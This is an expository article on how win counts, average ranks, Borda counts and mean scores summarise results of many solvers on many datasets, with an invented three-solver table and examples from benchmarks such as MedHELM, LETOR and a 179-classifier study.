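# Win counts and average ranks for comparing many solvers on many datasets

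## Comparing many solvers on many datasets

Win counts and average ranks each condense a table of test results into one number per competitor. Researchers produce such tables when they run several algorithms, trained models or optimization programs on the same datasets to find out which is best overall. A win count is the number of times a competitor beat the others. An average rank is a competitor's position on each dataset, where 1 is best, averaged over all the datasets. Both are common in machine learning and in contests between optimization programs, largely because scores from different datasets do not have to be on a common scale. But they can disagree with each other and with a plain average of the scores.

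A *solver* is any competitor in such a comparison, and the *pool* is the set of solvers in one comparison. A solver need not be a learning algorithm in the usual sense. For example, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used win rates to compare four harnesses, the programs that connect a language model to its tools and run it step by step.

### The table of results

Suppose researchers run each of *k* solvers on *n* datasets. The results form a table with one row per solver and one column per dataset. The entry $s_{ij}$ is the score of solver *i* on dataset *j*, for instance the percentage of test questions that the solver answered correctly. Some fields record errors instead, so lower is better. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series, has a table of this sort, with the datasets as rows. Either layout works as long as the reader knows whether higher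 or lower scores are better.

Real tables vary greatly in size. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 35 medical benchmarks, for a total of 315 scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) analyzed one table of 22 models on 57 exam subjects and another of 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks. The larger table has more than 108,000 entries, and a reader can do little with them until they are summarized.

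Some questions don't require summarizing results across datasets. Kazakov and Király (2019), in *Machine Learning Automation Toolbox (MLaut)*, imagine three prediction methods tested on records from 50 hospitals, one dataset per hospital. Someone who wants predictions for hospital 42 can look at the results for that hospital and mostly ignore the other 49, since one method may win there while none beats a trivial baseline in hospital 43. A 51st hospital has no results yet, so a summary over all the datasets is the natural guide there, assuming the new hospital resembles the old ones.

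### Why the scores are hard to average

The obvious summary of a row is its mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_{ij}$. This works well enough when every column measures the same thing in the same units, but many tables do not meet that condition.

The columns often use different metrics. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) studies a benchmark that scores some datasets by accuracy, others by v-measure (how well automatic clusters match known categories) and others by nDCG (how near the top of a list of search results the relevant documents come). A gain of 0.05 in nDCG doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in accuracy, so anyone who averages the two is assuming, usually without saying so, that equal gains in each are equivalent. Stanford's HELM project (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) had the same problem when it combined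 question answering, mathematics and translation in one leaderboard. *HELM Lite*, by Liang, Mai and colleagues, grants that an average is easy to understand but calls averaging different metrics "dubious semantically".

Averaging a single metric can mislead too, if its typical size varies across datasets. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (Painsky, 2026) gives the example of squared errors that are around 0.1 on one dataset and around 100 on another. If solver X has errors of 0.1 and 100, and solver Y has errors of 0.2 and 99, the mean error is 50.05 for X and 49.6 for Y. Y has the lower mean even though its error is twice that of X on the first dataset and only 1% lower on the second, because the first dataset has almost no effect on the mean.

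Some datasets are harder than others. The nine models in *MedHELM* scored between 0.74 and 0.85 on writing clinical notes and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administrative work. Such differences don't by themselves distort a ranking by mean score if every solver attempted every dataset, because a hard dataset lowers every solver's mean. But a dataset on which solvers differ by thirty points affects the order of the means far more than one on which they differ by two, whether or not it is more important. The same gap in scores can also represent different amounts of improvement. Going from 50% to 52% accuracy removes one error in 25, while going from 97% to 99% removes two in three.

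Ranking within each dataset avoids these problems. For each dataset, we sort the solvers from best to worst and replace each score with its position. Second place then means that exactly one solver did better, whether the dataset tests translation or arithmetic, so ranks can be averaged across datasets. In the example above, X ranks first on one dataset and Y on the other, so both have an average rank of 1.5.

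Researchers using ranks or win counts don't have to convert scores between datasets, but they still have to choose a metric for each one. Kazakov and Király point out that a ranking is always based on some underlying score, and a different score may give a different ranking on the same dataset. A rank also has no meaning without the list of solvers being compared, a limitation that Liang and colleagues acknowledged when they chose a win rate for their leaderboard.

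### Ordinal and cardinal summaries

A summary is *ordinal* if it uses only which solver beat which on each dataset, and *cardinal* if it also uses by how much. Gordienko and colleagues define this precisely. The scores on each dataset put the solvers in an order, possibly with ties, and the collection of all *n* orders is the *profile* of the table. An aggregation method takes the full table of scores and returns one overall order. The method is ordinal if the profile alone always determines that order, and cardinal otherwise.

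By definition, an ordinal method must return the same result when we replace the scores in any column with other numbers in the same order, such as their logarithms. The mean fails this test. With base-10 logarithms of the errors, the means are 0.50 for X and about 0.65 for Y, so X is now ahead. Both the raw error and its logarithm are reasonable scales, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them. The average rank is 1.5 for both solvers on either scale.

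Win counts and average ranks are ordinal. So is the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot, with datasets here serving as ballots. The mean and median of a solver's scores are cardinal, as are more careful summaries that first divide each error by the error of a reference solver. A cardinal summary can reflect how large the margins between solvers are, but it requires units in which equal margins on different datasets are equally important.

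Win counts and average ranks are both ordinal measures, but they can order the same solvers differently. Painsky gives an example with three algorithms on five datasets. One algorithm comes first once and second four times, and another comes first twice and third three times. The algorithm with two wins has a worse average rank than the one with a single win, 2.2 against 1.8.

### Where researchers use them now

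The language-model leaderboard *MedHELM* reports both a mean score and a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, and sorts its results by win rate. DeepSeek R1 led with a win rate of 66% and a mean of 0.75, while OpenAI's o3-mini had a win rate of 64% and the highest mean, 0.77. Lower down, Gemini 2.0 Flash was ahead of GPT-4o mini on win rate (42% against 39%) but behind it on the mean (0.70 against 0.71). These gaps are small, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the reversals are weak evidence about the models, but they show that the choice of column decided which model came first. The choice also mattered outside the leaderboard. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a question that the drug company Roche put to forecasters, was to be settled by the mean win rate on the live leaderboard.

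Text-embedding models turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The best-known benchmark for them is MTEB. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) extended it to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Gordienko and colleagues cite MTEB as the most notable leaderboard that uses the Borda count directly. Hakari Bench, a newer leaderboard for document retrieval, also sorts by a Borda score by default. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, however, describe the simple average as still dominant. They ranked the models on MTEB under 15 different schemes, on several selections of datasets, and found that only a few models stayed strong throughout.

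*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods for calibration, which means correcting a classifier's stated probabilities so that events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The comparison covered about 1,800 experiments, each treated as one "dataset" but consisting of a dataset paired with a classifier whose probabilities need correcting. All but 41 used tabular data, where the task is to predict one column of a spreadsheet from the others. *CalArena* ordered the methods by average win rate, which combined separate win rates for groups of experiments of very unequal size. For two-class problems, one tabular group had 832 experiments, another had 314, and the image group had 13. TabArena, the source of many of the classifiers, has a leaderboard of Elo ratings, which are strength scores like those used in chess.

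Researchers in time-series forecasting now commonly report an ordinal and a cardinal summary together. The average win rate in *fev-bench* (2025) is the probability that a model has a lower error than another model picked at random, on a task picked at random. This number ignores the size of differences and changes when new models join the benchmark, so *fev-bench* also reports a *skill score*, the average reduction in error relative to one fixed and very simple forecasting method. A skill score of 0 means the model is no better than that baseline, and 1 means its forecasts are perfect. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) and *Chronos-2* (2026) report the same pair. *Chronos-2* prefers the win rate to the average rank used in earlier papers, arguing that readers can interpret it more directly.

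The scoring rule decides the medals in the MiniZinc Challenge, an annual contest for programs that solve combinatorial problems such as routing and scheduling. Under this year's rules (MiniZinc, 2026), each program gets 20 minutes on each of 100 problem instances, and the organizers treat each instance as a voter that ranks the programs. A program earns one point for each rival whose answer is worse. If two answers are equally good, the programs split the point by running time, so one that took 10 seconds gets 0.75 and one that took 30 gets 0.25. The total is a Borda count with a cardinal element, since the size of the difference in running time affects the score when answers are equally good. Google's OR-Tools CP-SAT took gold in four of the five classes (MiniZinc, 2026).

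CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, announced that a neighboring contest, the 2026 pseudo-Boolean competition, would rank solvers mainly by penalized average running time, which counts an unsolved instance as twice the time limit. Problems in this competition have yes-or-no variables. The older ranking, by number of instances answered, remains as a secondary one.

### A small example

An invented table makes it easier to study how the summaries disagree. It gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three solvers, A, B and C, on seven datasets.

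| Solver | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Dataset 6 | Dataset 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 78 | 78 | 60 |
| B | 79 | 79 | 79 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 90 |

Each of the three solvers comes first on one summary of the same 21 numbers. A has the most first places, with four against two for B and one for C. B has the best average rank, 1.71, against 1.86 for A and 2.43 for C. C has the best mean accuracy, 80.0, against 78.0 for B and 76.6 for A. The order by first places (A, B, C) is the reverse of the order by mean accuracy. The table has only one metric, so different metrics cannot explain the disagreement.

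## First places, pairwise wins and average rank

In the running example, A leads on first places and B leads on average rank, although both summaries use the same seven orderings of the three solvers. The leaders differ because the two formulas give different amounts of credit for places below first. Suppose for now that every solver has a score on every dataset, that higher scores are better, and that no two solvers tie. As before, $s_{ij}$ is the score of solver *i* on dataset *j*, with *k* solvers and *n* datasets. $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

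### Two quantities called "number of wins"

The *first-place count* is the number of datasets on which a solver has the best score of the pool:

$$F_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{s_{ij}>s_{lj}\ \text{for every rival}\ l\}$$

Demšar, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, describes counting first places as a popular way to compare classifiers. Dividing a solver's count by the number of datasets, *n*, gives the share on which it came first, which some authors report as its "probability of achieving the maximum accuracy". For solver A, that share is 4/7, or 57%.

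*Pairwise wins* are the number of (dataset, rival) pairs in which the solver has the better score:

$$P_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{l\neq i}\mathbf{1}\{s_{ij}>s_{lj}\}$$

In *LETOR*, Qin, Liu and colleagues used this measure to compare eight algorithms on seven datasets and called it the "winning number". LETOR is a benchmark for algorithms that learn to order search results. The *mean win rate* $W_i$ is $P_i$ divided by the number of comparisons, $n(k-1)$.

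A paper that reports a solver's "number of wins" may mean first places or pairwise wins. In the example, A has four first places and eight pairwise wins. The totals over all solvers can show which is meant. With no ties, first places add up to *n* and pairwise wins add up to $nk(k-1)/2$, which are 7 and 21 in the example. Without the totals, a count above *n* must be pairwise wins, but a smaller count could be either, so the reader needs the definition.

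### Average rank gives the same order as pairwise wins

A solver's rank on a dataset is one plus the number of rivals that did better there:

$$r_{ij}=1+\sum_{l\neq i}\mathbf{1}\{s_{lj}>s_{ij}\}$$

The average rank $\bar r_i$ is the mean of these over the *n* datasets.

On each dataset the solver has $k-1$ rivals, of which $r_{ij}-1$ did better. Without ties it beat all the others, and there are $(k-1)-(r_{ij}-1)=k-r_{ij}$ of them. Adding this up over the datasets gives

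$$P_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}(k-r_{ij})=n(k-\bar r_i).$$

In the example, *n* is 7 and *k* is 3, so a solver's pairwise wins are 21 minus the sum of its ranks. The ranks sum to 13 for A, 12 for B and 17 for C, which leaves 8, 9 and 4 wins.

The Borda count is the same number again, because a solver in position $r$ on a dataset gets $k-r$ points, one for each rival it beat. The mean win rate follows by division, and *fev-bench* includes a proof of the result:

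$$W_i=1-\frac{\bar r_i-1}{k-1}$$

This gives 57% for A, 64% for B and 29% for C. Within one complete table, *n* and *k* are constants, so pairwise wins, mean win rate, Borda count and average rank always put the solvers in the same order. If a new method leads on mean win rate, its lead on average rank is therefore not additional evidence.

A solver's average rank also equals one plus the sum, over its rivals, of the share of datasets on which each rival did better. *Sequential Model-Based Ensemble Optimization* (Lacoste, Larochelle and colleagues, 2014) reports both pairwise wins and average ranks for four automatic ways of tuning a learning algorithm on 22 regression datasets. With support vector regression, the paper's own method beat its three rivals on 66%, 82% and 86% of the datasets, counting a tie as half a win. It therefore lost to them on 34%, 18% and 14%, and adding one to the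 sum of these shares gives 1.66, the average rank reported in the paper.

The four summaries differ in how easily they can be compared across tables. An average rank of 3 is poor among four solvers, where it means a win rate of 33%, but good among twenty, where it means 89%. Win rates are on a common scale from 0 to 1, but not all papers calculate them the same way. Gordienko and colleagues count each model as also matching itself, and divide by *k* rather than $k-1$. Their formula gives B a win rate of 76% instead of 64%, and would give 33% to a solver that came last everywhere. The choice of formula doesn't change the order of the solvers, but percentages from different papers can't be compared without checking how each was calculated.

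These measures require complete results. A solver with no score on some datasets has fewer chances to win, which by itself lowers its raw win count. A normalized winning number, which divides wins by the number of comparisons made, only partly corrects for this.

### Why the first-place count can disagree

The number of times each solver finished in each position is enough to calculate every summary so far.

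| Solver | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With three solvers, a first place gives a solver two pairwise wins, a second place one, and a third place none. Five of B's nine wins come from its five second places. Neither second nor third places add to the first-place count, so B gets no credit there for its second places, and A's count would be the same if its three last places had been second places.

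The two summaries are the same calculation with different values for second place. If a first place is worth 1 and a second place is worth *w*, A scores 4 and B scores $2+5w$, so B is ahead whenever *w* is above 0.4. The first-place count sets *w* to 0. The Borda count sets it to 0.5, which is not far above 0.4, so B's lead is fairly thin. The right value of *w* depends on what the researcher wants to know and can't be read from the table.

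The two counts agree when there are only two solvers, and can differ more as the pool grows. On one dataset there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of solvers, and from the winner alone we know the results of only the $k-1$ pairs that include it. That is a fraction $2/k$ of the pairs, or two thirds with three solvers and a quarter with eight. In very large pools, the first-place count barely distinguishes the solvers. Of the 4,507 models that Gordienko and colleagues analyzed on 24 reasoning tasks, at most 24 can have an outright first place, so at least 4,483 must have a count of zero.

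The LETOR results are a real example with eight solvers. The table below gives both counts for the mean average precision scores that Qin and colleagues published. Mean average precision is high when the relevant documents come near the top of the search results. There are no ties.

| Algorithm | First places | Pairwise wins | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListNet | 2 | 38 | 2.57 |
| AdaRank-MAP | 2 | 31 | 3.57 |
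| SVMMAP | 0 | 30 | 3.71 |
| Ranking SVM | 0 | 28 | 4.00 |
| AdaRank-NDCG | 1 | 26 | 4.29 |
| RankBoost | 2 | 21 | 5.00 |
| FRank | 0 | 16 | 5.71 |
| Regression | 0 | 6 | 7.14 |

RankBoost ties ListNet on first places, but it came sixth or seventh on each of the other five datasets and has little more than half of ListNet's pairwise wins. SVMMAP never came first, yet it has nine more pairwise wins than RankBoost. Ranking by first places alone would put SVMMAP at the bottom with plain regression.

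### Ties

Ties are common when a test has few questions, when it is so easy that several solvers get everything right, or when researchers round the scores before ranking them. Researchers use several conventions for handling ties, and the choice can decide which solver comes first.

To see how, suppose that in the running example A had scored 79 rather than 78 on datasets 5 and 6, tying with C behind B. The table shows the pairwise wins under three conventions, and its last row shows the win rate when tied comparisons are dropped.

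| Treatment of a tie | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit to either solver | 8 | 9 | 2 | B |
| Half a win to each | 9 | 9 | 3 | A and B level |
| A full win to each | 10 | 9 | 4 | A |
| Dropped from the count | 67% | 64% | 17% | A |

B doesn't tie with anyone, so its figures are the same throughout. A goes from second place to first purely because of the convention.

Each of the first three conventions has an equivalent in ranks. A and C tie for second and third place on datasets 5 and 6. Giving no credit for a tie is equivalent to ranking both third. Giving each half a win is equivalent to a shared rank of 2.5, the average of the two positions, and giving each a full win is equivalent to ranking both second, the minimum rank. The identity between pairwise wins and average rank holds under any of the three conventions, but only if wins and ranks use matching ones. For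 example, A and B both have an average rank of 1.71 with shared ranks, but if only strict wins count, B has nine wins to A's eight.

All of these conventions are in use. Qin and colleagues count only strict wins in their "winning number". Demšar and *fev-bench* both use shared ranks, and *fev-bench* also counts a tie as half a win. Enevoldsen and colleagues rank text-embedding models by the "tournament" version of the Borda count, which gives half a point for each tied rival. The win rate of Gordienko and colleagues gives full credit for a tie. Lacoste and colleagues use a rank formula that puts tied methods in the worse position, but a footnote gives each of them half a win.

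Half credit with shared ranks seems to be the best default. It keeps the total number of wins at $nk(k-1)/2$ however many ties there are, so a solver can't gain on the rest of the pool just by tying often, as it can with full credit. Strict counting has the opposite fault, since it scores a tie as a loss for both solvers, even when they tie for first place.

The way ties are handled usually has little effect on published results, but it can remove a lead. Demšar gives a table of four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. With shared ranks, the version with two tuned settings has the best average rank, 1.964, just ahead of a version with one tuned setting at 2.000. With minimum ranks both average 1.786, because the version with one tuned setting had four ties and the other had three. Similarly, on the LETOR measure that looks only at the top search result,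 FRank and RankBoost each have 20 strict wins. FRank also tied with a rival twice and RankBoost never did, so counting each tie as half a win puts FRank ahead by 21 to 20.

Demšar's table also shows how ties depend on rounding. On one dataset it lists two of the versions at 0.975 but ranks them second and third, presumably because the unrounded scores differ. Anyone recalculating the ranks from the printed scores would get a tie.

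Dropping ties is a more drastic change than the other three, because the denominator then varies between solvers. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats each question as a dataset and scores a model by how many of its *N* attempts were correct. Only $N+1$ scores are possible, so many models will tie. The paper's Borda score gives tied models a shared rank, while its win rate divides a model's wins by its wins plus losses. These two can order the models differently. In the extreme case, a model that beat one rival on one question and tied every other comparison would have a win rate of 100% but a Borda score barely above average.

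Ties also cause problems for first-place counts. In Demšar's table, all four versions of C4.5 score a perfect 1.000 on a mushroom dataset. A researcher can give each version a full first place, a quarter of one, or none. If joint winners all get full credit, the counts add up to more than the number of datasets, and the easiest datasets, which tell us least about the solvers, contribute the most first places.

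### Ranking before or after combining the scores

To compute pairwise wins or average ranks, we first order the solvers on each dataset, then combine the results across datasets. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019) call this *rank-then-aggregate* in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, a paper on contests between programs that analyze medical images. They describe the reverse procedure, *aggregate-then-rank*, as the most common one in these contests. The organizers average each program's scores over all the test images, then sort the programs by that average. They warn that the two procedures may produce different winners.

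In the running example (the original table, without ties), C has the best mean accuracy and B has the best average rank. The choice of average also matters. The median accuracies are 80 for A, 79 for B and 78 for C, so ranking the solvers by median gives A, B, C, the reverse of the order by mean. C's 90 on dataset 7 raises its mean a great deal but does not raise its median.

A third approach in these contests is to run a statistical test on every pair of programs and rank each program by how many others it significantly beats. Wiesenfarth and colleagues note that ties become more frequent under this approach as the number of programs grows.

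Most real comparisons average both raw scores and ranks, at different levels. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2018 contest, had ten tasks on different parts of the body, each with its own images. Organizers of such a contest can average a program's scores over the images within each task, rank the programs on each task, and then average those ranks over the tasks. Ordinary benchmarks are similar, since a solver's accuracy on one dataset is already an average over its questions. Even an "average rank" therefore involves averaging raw scores, unless the researchers rank the solvers on every question. The level at which solvers are ranked also determines the weights. Wiesenfarth and colleagues point out that when ranks are averaged over tasks, every task counts equally, however many images it has.

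One reason to average ranks is that ordering the solvers by average rank gives the overall ranking closest to the rankings on the individual datasets. Here, the distance between two rankings is the sum of the squared differences in each solver's position. In the running example, the total distance to the rankings on the seven datasets is 18 for the order B, A, C and 20 for A, B, C, the order by first places. This supports using the average rank, but the result depends on squaring the differences, and other definitions of distance can favor other orders.

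The order of operations makes no difference when the solvers are far enough apart. Wiesenfarth and colleagues simulated a contest with five algorithms and 50 test cases in which the best algorithm always scored between 0.9 and 1, the next between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. Each algorithm beat the next one in every case, so any reasonable procedure gives the same ranking. In the running example, however, no solver beats another on all seven datasets.

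### The question behind each number

A solver's first-place count divided by *n* is the probability that it is the best in the pool on a dataset picked at random from the table. This is useful to someone who plans to run every solver on each new problem and keep the best result, because it estimates how often a given solver would supply that result. It is a poor guide for choosing a single solver to use everywhere, because it doesn't measure how well the solver does on datasets where it doesn't win.

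The mean win rate is the chance that a solver beats a randomly chosen rival, and the average rank is its average finishing position. Both suit someone who wants a solver that is reliably near the top but can't compare scores across datasets. The mean score is the expected accuracy, and it is the natural choice when a point of accuracy matters equally on every dataset. In the running example, A has a 57% chance of being the best, B has a 64% chance of beating a random rival, and C has an expected accuracy of 80%. Which solver is "best overall" therefore depends on which of these measures the researcher chooses.

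Researchers usually care about datasets beyond the ones they tested. Kazakov and Király treat the average rank as an estimate of a solver's expected rank on a typical dataset from the same source. This requires the tested datasets to be a fair sample of those the solver will be used on. The competing solvers must also stay the same, since a rank is relative to the pool. Under the same two conditions, a win rate estimates the chance of a future win.

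## What ranks hide about the size of differences

In the running example, C scored one point less than B on six of the seven datasets and 20 points more on dataset 7. The average rank weights every dataset equally, so B has a much better average rank, at 1.71 against 2.43. If C had scored 70.01 on dataset 7 instead of 90, it would still have come first on that dataset, and every rank in the table would be the same. Its mean accuracy, however, would drop from 80.0 to 77.1, below B's 78.0. The ranks alone don't show whether C won on dataset 7 by 0.01 points or by 20.

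Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, argue that average ranks can favor a solver that many people would not choose. In their example, a solver has a 90% chance of a trivial loss to its rival and a 10% chance of a major gain. They write that many would prefer this solver, but the average rank strongly favors the rival. If only these two are compared, the average rank is 1.9 for the first solver and 1.1 for the rival.

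If the first solver wins on 10% of datasets by $G$ points and loses on the rest by $d$ points, the expected gain from choosing it is $0.1G-0.9d$, which is positive when $G$ is more than nine times $d$. C lost to B on six of seven datasets by a total of six points, so it had to win the seventh by more than six points to have the higher average score, and it won by 20.

This comparison assumes that a point is worth about the same on every dataset, since otherwise $G$ and $d$ can't be compared. It also assumes that the 10% chance of a major gain is known, but a small benchmark gives a poor estimate of it. If the true chance were 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the usual loss, yet ten datasets would still contain at least one major gain about 18% of the time.

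The solver that wins on more datasets often has the higher mean score too. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared five time series classifiers on 108 datasets, and in all ten pairs the classifier with more wins also had the higher mean accuracy. The win counts were less reliable for judging the size of the difference. If a tie counts as half a win, MultiROCKET beat InceptionTime on 64% of the datasets, with a mean accuracy gain of 1.6 percentage points. ROCKET beat ResNet on 67%, with a mean gain of 3.2 points.

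A published pair of solvers resembles B and C. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained more than 3,500 networks to compare models for long-term time-series forecasting on 14 datasets. Their conclusion became the title of a later version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026). Their own model, iPatch, which combines ideas from the earlier iTransformer and PatchTST, beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, but its mean squared error over all 14 was higher (worse), at 0.604 against 0.570.

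### Gaps smaller than the noise

Training a model involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights. A number called the *seed* determines these choices, so the same model trained with a different seed gets a slightly different score. If two solvers differ by less than this variation, their order is close to random, but the rank table still records a full win for one and a full loss for the other.

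Suppose the true errors of two solvers differ by $\delta$, and each measured error includes normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The better solver then has the lower measured error with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\delta=0.001$ and $\sigma=0.0015$, this is 68%, so the better solver loses on about a third of the datasets.

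Differences of this size are common in forecasting. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) includes a table typical of the field, in which three methods from 2025 have squared errors of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on one dataset when they forecast 96 steps ahead. The method with the lowest squared error has the highest absolute error of the three. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has really improved when a model lowers its squared error by 0.003.

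*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022) reports the noise in results from PatchTST, a forecasting model, when trained with different seeds on a weather dataset. The squared error varied by between ±0.0002 and ±0.0024, depending on the training method and how far ahead the model forecast.

Brigato and colleagues trained each model with three seeds and reported both the average and the best run, so we can compare the gaps between models with the variation between runs. On the same weather dataset, TimeXer came first with an average error of 0.2237, and PatchTST came second with 0.2245. This gap of 0.0008 is smaller than the 0.0010 difference between PatchTST's best run and its average. On two other datasets, the winner depends on whether we use the average or the best run. On Exchange, TimeXer beats iTransformer by average error (0.6973 against 0.6995), but iTransformer's best run beats TimeXer's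 (0.6621 against 0.6667). The order of PatchTST and TimeMixer also reverses on PedestrianCounts.

The settings chosen before training can matter more than the seed. Brigato and colleagues reduced the error of DLinear, a simple linear model, from 0.198 to 0.168 on one weather forecasting task by tuning its settings. This may help explain how several models in a row could each appear to be the best. The papers that introduced PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer each reported that their model had the lowest squared error in more than 80% of comparisons. When Brigato and colleagues gave five models the same tuning budget, these three had average ranks of 2.93, 3.00 and 2.93, close to the middle rank of 3.

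Noise also varies between datasets, which ranks don't reflect. Pinchuk (2026), in *TML-bench*, had ten language models build prediction programs for four data-science competitions, with five successful runs per setting. In one competition, many of the models had median errors within a few ten-thousandths of the best, which was 0.0562. In another, the best median was 0.065, while the middle half of one model's runs ranged from 0.070 to 0.222. Ranking the ten models puts nine places between first and last in both competitions, so a near-tie in one counts as much as a clear failure in the other. Pinchuk's main leaderboard uses a score that reflects the size of the gaps.

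Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. Some statistical tests treat two solvers as practically equivalent when they differ by less than a chosen threshold, but ordinary ranks have no such threshold.

### 179 classifiers on 121 datasets

A well-known comparison from 2014 tested 179 classifiers on 121 datasets and concluded that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were clearly the best family. Two random forests had the best average ranks, 32.9 and 33.1, followed by a support vector machine at 36.8. The researchers took the gap of 3.7 between second and third place as a sign that the two forests were "clearly better" than the rest.

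*Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey, 2016) re-examined the accuracies. The top-ranked forest beat the support vector machine on 56 datasets, lost on 55 and tied on eight, and the support vector machine had failed to run on the other two. The forest's winning margins added up to 220.4 percentage points and its losing margins to 219.6, a mean gain of about 0.007 points per dataset. The original study had reported totals of 193.8 and 139.8, but these belonged to the second-ranked forest and imply a mean gain of about 0.45 points per dataset. The top-ranked forest led the support vector machine by 3.9 in average rank and the second-ranked forest led it by 3.7, even though the second forest's mean gain in accuracy was much larger.

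When either classifier won, its average margin was about four points, but these margins nearly canceled out, leaving a net gain of 0.007 points. Someone choosing between the two for a particular dataset could therefore gain several points by testing both.

Wainberg and colleagues also found that the original researchers had tuned the classifiers on some of the examples they later used for testing. The researchers had also left out failed runs when averaging accuracy, so the averages covered different datasets. On the datasets that all eight leading classifiers could run, mean accuracy ranged only from 80.82% to 81.84%. The top-ranked forest came fourth, with 81.32%. A neural network that had come sixth by average rank came first by a tiny margin.

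### The same gap at different places

An average rank treats every step between neighboring places as equal. Painsky objects that it counts the gap between first and fifth the same as the gap between 21st and 25th. The solver in first place is often clearly better than the one in fifth, but the difference between 21st and 25th is typically negligible when the pool is large.

Which places are close together depends on the pool, though, and the pattern was the opposite in the 179-classifier study. Mean accuracy fell by only 2.0 points, from 82.0% to 80.0%, between average ranks of 32.9 and 60.5. It fell by 11.3 points, from 71.6% to 60.3%, over a similar distance between ranks 110.4 and 137.5. These means leave out failed runs, so they are approximate, but the contrast is large. Many of the strong classifiers had similar accuracy, while the weaker ones were further apart. A rule that gave extra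 weight to the top places would have magnified small differences here.

### Crowding

Crowding explains why the value of a rank varies. If X beats Y on a dataset and there are no ties, the gap between their ranks is

$$r_Y-r_X=1+m,$$

where $m$ is the number of solvers that scored between them. The rank gap counts how many solvers lie between the two scores, however close together those scores are.

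On dataset 1 of the running example, A scored 80 and B scored 79. Suppose the researchers add nine slightly different versions of A to the pool, scoring from 79.1 to 79.9 on dataset 1 and close to A's 60 on dataset 7. B drops from second to eleventh on dataset 1, ten places behind A, although it still trails A by only one point. On dataset 7, B is still only one place behind C, which beat it by 20 points.

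Crowding contributed to the forest's lead over the support vector machine in the 179-classifier study. A lead of 3.9 in average rank over 121 datasets is about 470 places in total. The forest won only one more dataset than it lost against the support vector machine, so their direct results account for very little of the lead. Most of it must come from classifiers that finished between them and from the two failed runs, for which the researchers substituted an average score.

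Real pools often contain near-copies. According to Wainberg and colleagues, the three best random forests in that study were one program from the R statistics language with different wrappers and settings. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers commonly release one language model in several sizes. For 37 models in HELM, Stanford's benchmark, Perlitz and colleagues drew new sets of test questions at random 1,000 times. Neighboring models often switched places, even when each draw was as large as the full set. The order of models two places apart was much more stable. Perlitz and colleagues expect that if many similar models were added, each one would move more places even though its score would vary barely more. A shift of ten places among a thousand models might then mean less than it does among 40.

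When many solvers score almost the same, a strong one can have a poor average rank. The top-ranked forest had an average rank of 32.9, so about 32 classifiers did better on a typical dataset. It still reached 94% of the best accuracy on average, and more than 90% of it on 102 of the 121 datasets.

### Outliers and scales: the case for ranks

Because ranks ignore the size of differences, changing one solver's score on one dataset can move its average rank by at most $(k-1)/n$, however extreme the score. In the running example, this limit is 2/7, or about 0.29. The solver's mean accuracy could change by as much as 14.3 points, and a mean error could change without limit.

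C's lead in mean accuracy depends on dataset 7. Without it, A and B both average 79.3 and C falls from first to last with 78.3. C also comes last by average rank, with or without dataset 7.

The forecasting results show both problems. The table below gives five models' mean squared error on all 14 datasets, their mean squared error without the MotorImagery dataset, and their average rank on all 14.

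| Model | Mean error | Mean error without MotorImagery | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 0.71 | 0.49 | 2.93 |
| PatchTST | 0.74 | 0.50 | 2.93 |
| DLinear | 0.80 | 0.51 | 3.21 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2,593 | 3.00 |

iTransformer seems to be clearly the best by mean error, but nearly all of its lead comes from MotorImagery, where its error was 1.69 and the next best was 3.65. Without that dataset, the first four models are almost level, which is also what the average ranks suggest.

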